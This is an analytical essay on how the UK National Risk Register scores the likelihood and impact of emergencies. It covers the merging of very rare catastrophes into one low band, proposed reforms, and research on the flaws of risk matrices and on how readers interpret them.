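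Deaths rise about fivefold with each step, like the likelihood bands, but costs rise tenfold. This matters when officials combine the scores, because the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death rises with the score. The 2020 register sets the cost boundaries at £10 million, £100 million, £1 billion and £10 billion. At the boundary between scores of 1 and 2, eight deaths correspond to £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. The amount per death doubles at each later boundary, reaching £10 million between scores of 4 and 5, where 1,000 deaths correspond to £10 billion.

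If the scores for deaths and economic cost carry equal weight, the cost treated as equivalent to one death is eight times as high at the threshold for the top score as at the threshold between scores 1 and 2. The scale is therefore relatively more sensitive to deaths than to costs in the largest emergencies. Nobody designed it to put a price on life, though, and it also counts other harms.

In its 2020 register, the UK government published indicators for several other harms, and their steps are less regular. The indicators for healthcare describe what share of the population would lose services and for how long:

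| Impact score | Share of population without health and care services | Duration | Increase in person-hours over the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6 hours | – |
| 2 | 2% | 12 hours | 4 times |
| 3 | 10% | 12 hours | 5 times |
| 4 | 20% | 7 days | 28 times |
| 5 | 40% | 30 days | About 9 times |

The jump from 3 to 4 is much larger than the others. A two-day loss of services for a fifth of the population would therefore be well above the example for a 3 but well below the example for a 4.

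Some kinds of harm have no natural unit. The lowest indicator for international relations is "moderate damage" to relations with any other country, and the highest is "significant damage" to relations with a key ally. The environmental indicators run from contamination of a building for up to a month to contamination of cities or a region for more than five years. These descriptions put outcomes in a sensible order, but it would be hard to argue that each is five or ten times as bad as the one before.

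The government warned in 2020 that the indicators were not criteria a risk had to meet. Some risks have individual harms that are worse than their overall score suggests, partly because deaths are only one measure among many. In the older method that the Cabinet Office gave to the Covid-19 Inquiry, human welfare alone had nine indicators, including demand for temporary shelter and the number of British nationals to evacuate from abroad.

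The method for combining the seven scores into one has changed over time. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) calculated overall impact as the plain average of five scores, for deaths, injuries, social disruption, economic harm and psychological effects. A disaster that scored 5 for deaths and injuries but 1 for the other three would have averaged 2.6, near the middle of the scale, despite killing more people than many emergencies with higher overall scores.

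In its 2026 guide, the UK government says that the most severe consequences drive the impact score. This suggests that a very high score for one kind of harm now counts for more than it would in a plain average. That seems a clear improvement for rating disasters that cause mostly one kind of harm. The government hasn't published the formula, so readers can't work out how much more such a score counts.

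The scores also mainly measure harm within the UK, even when the event happens elsewhere. The 2025 register gives an impact score of 4 to a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. A nuclear exchange could do far more harm worldwide than most of the events that score 5, but the rating makes sense for a department that has to plan for the effects on Britain.

### How the likelihood scale changed

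In its first register, in 2008, the UK government charted only how likely the main risks were relative to each other, without giving percentages. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) did the same, and cautioned that an exact comparison was impossible because each group on the chart loosely represented several specific risks.

By 2012 the Cabinet Office had numerical bands for accidents and natural hazards. They were twice as wide as today's, with tenfold steps instead of fivefold ones, and they reached down to 1 in 20,000 over five years:

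| Likelihood score | Scale in the 2012 and 2013 registers | As a percentage | Current scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 1 in 2 | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | 5–50% | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 | 0.5–5% | 1–5% |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 | 0.05–0.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 0.005–0.05% | Under 0.2% |

In 2013 the Cabinet Office moved public disorder one column to the left on this scale, which lowered its rated likelihood roughly tenfold. Officials said the move reflected a better understanding of the risk after the 2011 riots.

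Attacks had a separate chart. Its horizontal axis showed "relative plausibility" from low to high, with no percentages. The Cabinet Office said the two charts were not directly comparable. An attack with "high" plausibility did not necessarily have a better than even chance, although an accident in the same column did. For planning, officials gave the same priority to anything in the top right quarter of either chart.

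The 2017 register still had two charts, and the Cabinet Office said each step on the likelihood scale for accidents and hazards was "roughly tenfold". A hazard still needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years to be included in the assessment. The 2015 edition therefore probably used the same scale.

In its classified 2019 assessment, the UK government put attacks and accidents on one matrix, expressed the likelihood of both as percentages, and made each column five times as likely as the one before. These changes reached the public in the 2020 register. That edition also rated each scenario's chance of happening in the next year instead of the next five, so readers can't compare a hazard's 2020 position with its 2017 position without converting one of them.

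The UK government printed the current percentages in the 2023 register, which again used a five-year window for accidents and hazards. The change of scale alone gives three groups of hazards a different score from the one they would have had in 2013. Those with a 25–50% chance move from 4 to 5, those with a 0.5–1% chance from 3 to 2, and those with a 0.05–0.2% chance from 2 to 1.

A single matrix is easier to use because local planners no longer have to compare a percentage with a word. It may also lead people to trust the likelihoods of attacks too much. In 2012 and 2013 the Cabinet Office described its assessment of attacks as more subjective than its assessment of hazards. Assessors still rely on judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability, but the results now look as precise as a flood estimate based on decades of river measurements. However, percentages can be checked against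 outcomes over many cases, which "medium plausibility" is too vague to allow.

The narrower bands give more detail about fairly likely events and less about very unlikely ones. The old scale gave different scores to hazards with a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance over five years. On the current scale, both score 1.

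## The lowest band: how very rare events are merged

On the 2025 matrix, the lowest likelihood band (under 0.2%) contained two of the events with the highest impact score: an accident at a British nuclear power station and a release of radiation from a nuclear site abroad. The Record, a cyber security news site, counted only five catastrophic scenarios in the register before the 2026 edition, so this band held two of the five worst risks.

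The 2026 edition seems to have added a third. On the matrix in the UK government's guide, the two nuclear entries share a square with entry 7, an attack using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The guide lists CBRN entries 7, 8 and 9 but doesn't say which is which. Only entry 7 has the top impact score, so it is presumably the larger-scale attack. However, the Cabinet Office's online register page *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* is also numbered 7.

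If entry 7 is the larger-scale attack, its likelihood rating has fallen from 1–5% to under 0.2%, at least a fivefold drop. Staffordshire Prepared still listed the attack at 1–5% in April 2026. The government has explained the change only in general terms, saying that further evidence has strengthened several of its assessments of terrorist and state threats. Averaging may also have contributed, since the Cabinet Office plots at least some CBRN attacks as the average of several scenarios.

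At least 15 of the 73 points on the 2026 matrix are in the lowest column. Going by the order of entries in the 2025 register, they include explosions at chemical sites and pipelines, an aviation collision, an accident involving a large passenger ship and the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. Their impact scores run from 2 to 5.

Readers can learn little about how unlikely any of these events is. The Cabinet Office's online entry *Civil nuclear accident* rates the likelihood as "very low" and shows uncertainty bars on both sides of the estimate. But the column for the lowest band has no printed lower limit, so the lower bar could end at 1 in 1,000 or at 1 in 100,000.

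### The inclusion floor

The classified assessment has had a lower limit on likelihood. The Cabinet Office generally required evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a method document published by the Covid-19 Inquiry and apparently written for the 2019 assessment. Officials placed anything less likely "under review", which meant they might consider it again later but did not score it.

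The document misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct percentage is 0.001%. Somebody probably added a percent sign to the decimal 0.00001. Officials almost certainly meant the fraction, because it appears twice and matches the minimum in the older public registers, which was 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 per year.

Attacks could also qualify under a test with no numerical threshold. Officials could include an attack if they had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the UK was vulnerable to it. This test suits attacks because nobody has a long record of past ones, but it means an attack in the lowest band could in principle be less likely than 1 in 100,000.

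It is unclear whether the floor still applies. The UK's 2025 register describes the threshold for inclusion only in terms of impact, and the government's 2026 guide says only that every listed risk is a realistic possibility that would affect the whole country. Officials may have kept the old figure in classified guidance, changed it when they lengthened the time window, or dropped it.

If the floor still applies, the lowest band for accidents and natural hazards runs from 0.005% to 0.2% over five years. An event at the top of that band is forty times as likely as one at the bottom, whereas the middle bands each span a factor of five. If the government has dropped the floor, the lowest band has no lower limit.

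The width of this band has changed a lot over the years, mostly as a side effect of other changes. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of its review of the government's method, reproduces the 2020 matrix, on which the lowest band covered anything with less than a 1 in 500 chance in a single year. With the same floor throughout, the figures for hazards are:

| Register | Top of the lowest band | Equivalent annual chance | Ratio of top to floor |
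|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 in 2,000 over five years | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 2020 | 1 in 500 over one year | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| 2023 to 2026 | 1 in 500 over five years | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |

The current band is much narrower than the 2020 band because the longer window moved many fairly rare events up into the second band. It is still four times as wide as the 2013 band.

A minimum likelihood also affects how officials should define a scenario. Suppose twenty different pathogens each have a 1 in 200,000 chance a year of causing a disastrous laboratory accident. A department that assessed them separately would exclude all twenty. If it treated them as one risk, the annual chance would be about 1 in 10,000, ten times the minimum. The Cabinet Office encouraged departments to use generic scenarios that represent a type of risk, which helps if someone notices that the separate dangers belong together.

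### Two risks with the same scores

On the UK scale, two disasters can both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact even if the expected loss from one is more than 300 times that from the other. For example, a disaster that has a 0.15% chance of happening over five years and would kill 2,000 people has an expected loss of 3 deaths. A disaster that has a 0.01% chance over the same period and would kill 10 million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths.

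The lowest likelihood band is only partly responsible for the two disasters looking alike on the matrix. The larger disaster is 15 times less likely than the smaller one but 5,000 times as deadly, and both receive the top impact score. If the government split the lowest likelihood band but left the impact scale alone, the larger disaster would move left and stay in the same row. The matrix would then be more misleading, because readers would see that the larger disaster was less likely but not that it was worse.

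Any corner square of the matrix can hold a wide range of risks, but the range is especially wide in the square for very unlikely catastrophes. Expected losses there run from about 0.05 deaths, for an event that has the minimum probability for inclusion and kills just over 1,000 people, to about 134,000 deaths, for an event that has a chance of almost 0.2% and kills everyone in a country of 67 million. The highest figure is more than two million times the lowest. In the middle square, where both scores are 3, expected losses run from 0.4 deaths (1% × 41) to 10 deaths (5% × 200), so the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

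These sums don't show that very rare catastrophes should dominate government planning. The pandemic in the register has an expected loss of at least 42,000 deaths over five years. A disaster that kills 10 million people would need a likelihood of 0.42% to match that, more than twice the limit of the lowest band. But an expected loss of 1,000 deaths equals that of an event certain to kill 1,000 people, which officials would surely give a great deal of attention.

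Expected deaths may also understate the importance of the largest disasters. A country that loses 10 million people, unlike one that loses 2,000, may not be able to rely on its hospitals, farms and government to keep working, and more people could die as a result.

### Asteroids, giant eruptions and engineered pandemics

On the five-year scale, a hazard falls in the lowest band if it happens less than once in 2,500 years on average, and below the old inclusion floor if it happens less than once in 100,000 years. These two limits can be used to test the scale on disasters that the register doesn't list separately.

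Asteroids at least a kilometre across, large enough to disrupt the global climate, hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. The chance of an impact over five years is about 0.001%, a fifth of the minimum, so officials would leave it out. If an impact would kill a quarter of the UK's population, the expected loss over the five years would be about 170 deaths, compared with 3 for the smaller disaster in the example above, which the government would include.

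In this case, however, the long-run frequency overstates the present danger, because astronomers have found more than nine-tenths of the asteroids of this size that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next century. The remaining chance is therefore at least ten times lower, and the expected loss is below 17 deaths. Smaller asteroids hit more often but do most of their damage locally. One about 140 metres across hits the Earth perhaps once in 20,000 years, and the UK covers about a two-thousandth of the Earth's surface, so a direct hit on the UK should happen about once in 40 million years. Excluding asteroids from a five-year emergency plan seems reasonable.

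The largest volcanic eruptions throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and estimates of their frequency range from about one in 5,000 years to one in 50,000 years. The chance of one over five years is therefore between 0.1% and 0.01%. An eruption of this size could ruin harvests around the world, so it would matter to the UK wherever it happened. It would be above the floor and would score 1 for likelihood whether the chance was 0.1% or 0.01%, although the expected loss would be ten times as high at 0.1%.

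Staffordshire Prepared rates the register's entry for volcanic eruptions at 5–25% with a medium impact. That entry must describe something much smaller and more frequent than the eruption of Tambora, which brought failed harvests to Europe in 1816. Eruptions on Tambora's scale happen only once or twice in a thousand years, which is a chance of 0.5–1% over five years. One would score 2 for likelihood, so neither the lowest band nor the floor explains why it isn't plotted separately. Officials may have decided that other entries covered its consequences.

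Nobody has ever caused an engineered pandemic, so officials would have no frequency to use and would have to judge intent, capability and vulnerability over a two-year window. A score of 1 would mean an annual chance of under 0.1%. If that chance stayed the same for a century, the total could be up to 9.5%, while an event at the old floor of 1 in 100,000 a year would have a 0.1% chance over the same period. Two experts could therefore both agree with the government's score even if one thought an engineered pandemic this century was a remote possibility and the other put the chance at roughly one in ten.

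Officials may have already scored an engineered pandemic. The register groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and the government doesn't publish the scenarios behind that group. If the larger-scale CBRN entry includes an engineered pandemic, the pandemic has the same impact score as a chemical attack that kills 2,000 people.

The width of the band matters more for a danger like this, whose likelihood can change quickly, than for asteroids. In evidence to the House of Lords committee on extreme risks, a research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, argued that governments should examine a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Under the current scale, the likelihood of an attack could rise 38-fold over two years, from 0.005% to 0.19%, without any change in its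 score on the register.

### Arguments for one wide band

The best argument for the wide band is that officials can't estimate very small probabilities well enough to divide them into narrower bands. The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that likelihood is especially hard to quantify for events that have never happened and for malicious threats. The Lords committee found that the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate can span a factor of ten or more. If officials can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, separate scores would give readers a false impression of precision.

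This is a good reason to avoid narrow bands, but it doesn't require a single band with no lower limit. The government could use tenfold steps for very rare events, as it did in 2013, and keep fivefold steps for the rest. It could also show the uncertainty with bars, as officials already do on the pages for individual risks. A bar from 0.01% to 0.1% is more informative than a score of 1. Precision also varies between risks. Astronomers know the chance of a large asteroid impact far better than anyone knows the chance of an engineered pandemic, and the band doesn't show this difference.

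The government also wants organisations to plan in proportion to the risk, which requires some estimate of both likelihood and harm. Suppose a government will pay up to £2 million to prevent one death. Over five years, removing the risk with 3 expected deaths would be worth £6 million, and removing the one with 1,000 would be worth £2 billion. Even a 1% reduction in the larger risk would be worth £20 million. Officials who relied on the scores alone would treat the two risks as equally deserving of money.

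The UK Government relies most on the argument that different disasters share consequences. In its 2022 reply to the Lords committee, it said that general capabilities provide "some degree of preparedness against unforeseen risks". This is a fair answer for a rare event whose effects are no larger than those of events in the register.

General capabilities help with unexpected events of a familiar size, but they offer much less reassurance about larger ones. Some of the events excluded because they fall below the bottom of the likelihood scale would be larger than any in the assessment. As the House of Lords committee explained, officials set the national planning assumptions by taking the greatest plausible scale and duration of each consequence across the risks in the assessment, so an excluded event cannot raise those maximums. If the worst scenario in the assessment has 840,000 deaths,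 planners have no reason to ask how the country would bury 10 million people.

### What the critics proposed

The Lords committee criticised a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks and complained that officials gave poorly known likelihoods too much influence over what the country prepared for. But it accepted some of the government's case. It called general resilience the right response to unpredictable risks and wanted the assessment to focus more on common consequences. It also doubted that many likelihoods could be quantified accurately, so it did not ask for finer likelihood bands.

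Some of its witnesses described how this happens. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, said it was easy to focus on likelihood and forget that some rare events are too harmful to set aside. He also recalled senior policymakers reacting with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions of people. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned decision-makers not to use a risk's position on the matrix to decide how much attention to give it.

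The committee therefore proposed supplementing the general planning with a short list of risks that had very high consequences or needed specialised plans. It wanted a 15-year assessment of low-likelihood risks and of the most significant ones. This would have partly restored the longer view of the first National Security Risk Assessment, which looked 20 years ahead. However, that first assessment gave the greatest weight to risks that were more likely and would have the greatest impact, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, so it was not designed to favour rare events.

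The committee also recommended grouping risks by a system that the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn devised. Renn separates dangers known to be improbable, such as accidents at nuclear and large chemical plants, from dangers whose likelihood is very uncertain. He calls the first kind "Damocles' sword". This distinction would be useful in the lowest band, where a nuclear accident that engineers have studied for decades has the same score as an attack about which analysts may know very little.

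The Royal Academy of Engineering went further and designed an assessment that doesn't start from likelihood. Officials would develop several scenarios for each risk and work out the range of harm. They would then judge how well prepared the country was, both for the consequences that many risks share and for those specific to that risk. They would plot the results on a matrix of impact against preparedness, and the government would prioritise risks with high impact and low preparedness. The Academy tried the method on flooding with staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

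An advantage of this design is that officials can observe preparedness by counting hospital beds and testing emergency plans, but they can't observe the annual chance of a pandemic. A risk would also move on the matrix when the government acted on it. The difficulty is deciding which unlikely events deserve the effort. The UK is probably unprepared for both an asteroid strike and an engineered pandemic, and the impact of either could be enormous, so the two might occupy nearly the same place on the matrix. The Academy proposed setting initial priorities by how much work each risk required and choosing measures that the country would be least likely to regret. It agreed that likelihood would still matter for frequent events and for capabilities that take a long time to build, but it had not investigated how to add it to the matrix.

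*Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had also called for reform earlier in 2021. It focused more on who should be responsible for extreme risks than on how to draw the matrix, and proposed a government chief risk officer. The Lords committee wanted such an officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would audit departments' work from outside.

### What the government accepted

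The government agreed in principle with most of the committee's recommendations on the assessment, but its specific commitments were narrower.

| Proposal | Made by | Government's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over five years | House of Lords | Yes where appropriate, but not for malicious risks | Five years for accidents and hazards, two for attacks |
| Add a 15-year assessment of low-likelihood and major risks | House of Lords | No commitment | No such assessment in the public register |
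| Use several scenarios | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Yes, where they would reduce uncertainty and need a different response | Most risks still have one point on the matrix |
| Assess vulnerability or preparedness as well as impact | House of Lords, Royal Academy of Engineering | Would consider a greater focus on vulnerability | A pilot on preparedness was in development in 2025 |
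| Group risks by Renn's categories | House of Lords | Would give them "due consideration" | The 2025 register still groups risks by theme |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | House of Lords, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Would consider it after other reviews | A new resilience directorate inside the Cabinet Office |

The government worried that a chief risk officer could weaken the accountability of the departments already responsible for each risk. The concern is fair, but an outside auditor would not have to take over a department's duties. In the House of Lords debate in January 2023, a minister pointed instead to the new directorate and a separate crisis unit, both in the Cabinet Office.

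The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) reports that the Academy's findings contributed to changes in that year's assessment and register. Officials also separated chronic risks from acute ones, as the Academy had recommended, and began updating risks continuously.

These changes barely affect how the rarest events are rated. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance has a 0.05% chance over five years, so it scores 1, as it would over one year. The 15-year window that the Lords committee wanted would raise the figure to only 0.15%, still in the lowest band. A matrix of impact against preparedness would not separate the two disasters in the earlier example either, because 2,000 deaths and 10 million deaths would remain in the same row unless officials also divided the top impact score.

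Extending both scales would separate the two disasters. If the government continued its fivefold steps, the next likelihood boundaries below 0.2% would be 0.04% and 0.008%. The boundaries for deaths above 1,000 would be 5,000, 25,000, 125,000, 625,000, about 3.1 million and about 15.6 million. The disaster that kills 10 million people would then be one column to the left of the one that kills 2,000, and five rows above it. The pandemic in the register would be in the row for 625,000 to 3.1 million deaths, four rows above the row for 1,000 to 5,000.

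The extra rows and columns would make the matrix larger and leave many of its squares empty, which is a drawback for busy planners. A simpler change would be to print the estimated percentage and death toll beside each catastrophic entry, with a range for each. For nuclear accidents and other hazards, the government would only have to publish figures it already has, though it might reasonably withhold them for some attacks.

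## What a risk matrix can and cannot rank

Readers often can't tell from a risk matrix which of two risks is bigger, even when the risks are in different squares. This problem affects the whole matrix, and the lowest band is an extreme case of it.

An accident with a 6% chance of killing 250 people scores 4 for both likelihood and impact on the UK scale. One with a 24% chance of killing 190 people scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The first is a square higher on the matrix, but its expected loss is 15 deaths, compared with about 46 for the second. A risk that scores higher than another on both axes is certain to be bigger. Otherwise, which risk is bigger usually depends on where each falls within its bands.

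The 2026 matrix from the Staffordshire Resilience Forum, which uses the national likelihood bands, contains 64 risks, or 2,016 pairs. In 536 pairs (27%), one risk scores higher on both likelihood and impact. In 636 pairs, the likelier risk has the lower impact score, and in the other 844 the two risks have the same score on at least one axis.

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against ranking risks with a matrix in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Cox was writing about matrices that turn each square into a priority level, such as low, medium or high. A single level gives readers less information than two separate scores, which may partly explain why Cox's figure is lower than the one for Staffordshire.

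### Cox's three conditions

Many organisations colour the squares of their matrix green, yellow and red. Cox asked what rules the colours must follow to agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof and sets out three conditions. "Weak consistency" requires every risk in a red square to be bigger than every risk in a green square. "Betweenness" requires a risk whose likelihood and impact both rise gradually to pass through another colour between green and red. "Consistent colouring" means that risks of equal size should have the same colour.

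No grid can fully satisfy the last condition. A less likely event has to be more harmful to have the same expected loss, so risks with equal expected loss lie along a downward-sloping curve. The grid lines are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts through several squares. Cox therefore applied the condition only to red and green, and allowed exceptions for the colours in between.

Even so, very few colourings pass. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. The middle square, with both values between 0.4 and 0.6, contains risks from 0.16 to 0.36. The square to its right contains risks from 0.24 to 0.48. These ranges overlap, so one square can't be green if the other is red. The same is true of any two squares that share an edge.

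Squares in the left column and the bottom row can't be red, because each of them contains risks with an expected loss close to zero. An event with the maximum harm and a probability of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.01, but the bottom left square, which is green, contains risks with expected losses of up to 0.04.

Cox then proved that the left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and that the second column and second row can't contain red. This leaves only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid, with one red square in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with four red squares. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that a five-by-five grid has two.

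On a grid like this, the most harmful event imaginable would be rated green if its probability were in the lowest column. That seems a poor way to treat catastrophes, but it follows from dividing the axes into equal steps. The lowest column then covers probabilities from 0% to 20%, a range that would include nearly all the risks in the UK register.

### Risks in the wrong order

One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks. The first releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second releases ten pounds once a week. On the matrix in a US military standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent". The first gets a medium rating because a one-ounce spill has negligible severity, and the second gets a high rating. But the first leak releases 840 ounces a week (5 × 24 × 7), or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

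The order is wrong because the top frequency category covers both a weekly event and one that happens every twelve minutes. The UK's top likelihood band has a similar weakness because officials score the chance that a scenario happens at least once. An event that would probably happen ten times in five years therefore gets the same score as one with a 30% chance of happening at all.

Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more harmful risks tend to be less likely. In a two-by-two grid that divides both axes at 0.5, a risk is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. If the probability and impact of every risk add up to 0.75, a risk with values of 0.65 and 0.10 is medium and has an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with values of 0.40 and 0.35 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller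 expected loss than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

Staffordshire's risks lean slightly in this direction, since the likelier risk in a pair more often has the lower impact than the higher. The tendency is far weaker than in the example, and a five-by-five grid is much more detailed than a two-by-two one, so the matrix is still useful. But Cox's warning applies to the kind of risks governments have to compare.

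*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) later examined matrices used in the oil and gas industry, reviewing 30 papers that promoted them as good practice. All 30 contained matrices that broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a yellow square could contain a bigger risk than the red ones. In one illustration, a 5% chance of losing $250 million, an expected loss of $12.5 million, was yellow, while the largest expected loss among the red risks was $11.25 million.

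Many companies multiply the two scores to get a single number for each risk, and the resulting order can depend on which end of the scale they call 1. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of the same research in a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that five of the 30 papers gave the lowest number to the worst outcome and the other 25 gave it the highest. The effect is easy to see in a drilling example that Thomas and colleagues adapted from an article in the magazine *World Oil*, which has six levels on each axis:

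| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Likelihood × impact if 6 is worst | Likelihood × impact if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The researchers also found that small changes to the category boundaries could greatly change the order. Part of the problem with the blowout is that the top category is open-ended, so a $20 million loss falls in the same category as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo disaster. Critics call this loss of information "range compression", and the UK's top impact score has the same problem.

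People's scoring habits can compress the range further. The consultant Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) with Dylan Evans, found that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), about 75% of scores on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. If that were true of both axes independently, 56% of risks would be in four of the 25 squares. In Staffordshire, 22 of the 64 risks (34%) are in those squares. UK departments start from a percentage, which may make it harder to settle on a middle score.

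Krisper concludes that organisations should abandon matrices and calculate with probability distributions instead. This would preserve differences that the bands hide, but it would not improve the estimates. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods can also omit important factors, and that years may pass before anyone finds out whether an assessment was right. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they conceded that using one may be better than doing nothing, because it makes people discuss the risks.

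### What logarithmic axes can fix

Logarithmic axes, like those on the UK matrix, solve part of the problem. On these axes, risks with the same expected loss lie along a straight diagonal instead of a curve, and squares on the same diagonal cover nearly the same range. Readers can find the diagonal by adding the two scores. For the twelve UK squares with a likelihood score of 2 to 5 and an impact score of 2 to 4, the ranges for deaths are:

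| Sum of the two scores | Expected deaths over the window |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02–0.4 |
| 5 | 0.08–2 |
| 6 | 0.4–10 |
| 7 | 2–50 |
| 8 | 10–250 |
| 9 | 50–1,000 |

Only neighbouring diagonals overlap in the sizes of risk they cover, so a designer can make every red risk bigger than every green one by leaving a yellow diagonal between them. Betweenness, the requirement that a risk growing from green to red pass through yellow, takes two yellow diagonals, because a risk that rises through the corner of a square skips one.

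Primatech, a process safety company, similarly acknowledges that matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, but says designers can prevent this by identifying the risk formula behind the matrix and assigning priority levels to match. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses tenfold bands on both axes, so its diagonals would work the same way.

The UK's diagonals rank risks correctly by deaths because deaths and likelihood both rise about fivefold with each step. Economic costs rise tenfold with each step, so one step up in impact offsets nearly one and a half steps down in likelihood. A colour scheme that ranks risks correctly by deaths would therefore misrank some by economic cost.

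Logarithmic axes also don't help along two edges of the UK matrix. The lowest likelihood band has no printed lower limit, so any square in that column could contain risks close to zero and can't safely be red. The top impact score has no upper limit, so any square in that row could contain enormous risks and can't safely be green. The top left corner, where the two edges meet, therefore has to be yellow, whether the disaster in it would kill 2,000 people or 10 million.

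In Staffordshire, 15 of the 64 risks are on these two edges, including the pandemic, both nuclear accidents, the larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and a failure of the national electricity grid. A reader can therefore use the matrix to rank moderate emergencies fairly well, but not the worst ones. The Ministry of Defence advises making each axis cover the full range of possible outcomes. The UK register's impact axis does so only because its top row is open-ended.

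### Display, ranking and spending

The risk consultant Julian Talbot defends matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2018). He accepts that they have many limitations but values them for presenting complex information concisely and prompting discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He says matrices show relative priority but are not meant for allocating resources.

Cox would agree about resources, because the best use of money depends on what it can achieve as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose £10 million could reduce either an expected loss of 100 deaths by 1% or an expected loss of 10 deaths by half. The second option would prevent five expected deaths and the first only one, even though the first risk is ten times as large. A matrix of likelihood and impact does not show how much the money would reduce each risk.

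However, the two jobs are hard to separate. Talbot also recommends matrices for focusing decision-makers on the highest-priority risks, and the Ministry of Defence describes them as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. Decision-makers who set a risk aside at this stage are unlikely to learn later that it would have been cheap to reduce. Using the matrix purely for display is more realistic in the UK's public register, where readers can turn to a separate page about each risk.

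A matrix is also a poor way to show how risks combine. In the older method that the Cabinet Office described to the Covid-19 Inquiry, officials scored only single events and recorded "linked" and "compound" risks separately. Linked risks share a cause or cause each other, such as storms and river flooding. Compound risks make each other worse without sharing a cause, as when very cold weather increases the harm from a fuel shortage. Two moderate risks that tend to occur together could be worse than a single risk in a higher square, but no point on the matrix represents the pair.

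Forecasters in many countries use risk matrices to decide what level of public warning to issue. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) points out that this can produce perverse results and that forecasters lack objective ways to check them. It proposes a warning system based on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its effects will be. The same approach would suit a national register that gave several scenarios for each risk, which the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted, though officials have far less data on pandemics than forecasters have on storms.

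### How people read the grid

A well-designed matrix can still mislead people who don't understand its axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments that tested this with members of the UK public, using the likelihood bands from the National Risk Register.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw information about hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder questions that required using the scale to compare risks.

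One of the harder questions was which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. On a scale with fivefold steps, moving down one step from 10% to 2% removes 8 percentage points, while moving from 0.4% to 0.08% removes 0.32. The first reduction is 25 times as large, but someone who treats the scores as ordinary numbers would think the two were equal.

| Format | Basic questions correct (out of 8) | Comparisons correct (out of 18) |
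|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
| Logarithmic cells | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text | 6.48 | 7.21 |

Most people could read a risk's scores but struggled to compare risks. The standard matrix is meant to make comparison easy, but it was not significantly better than text. Only the version with logarithmic cells beat text significantly, by about half a question.

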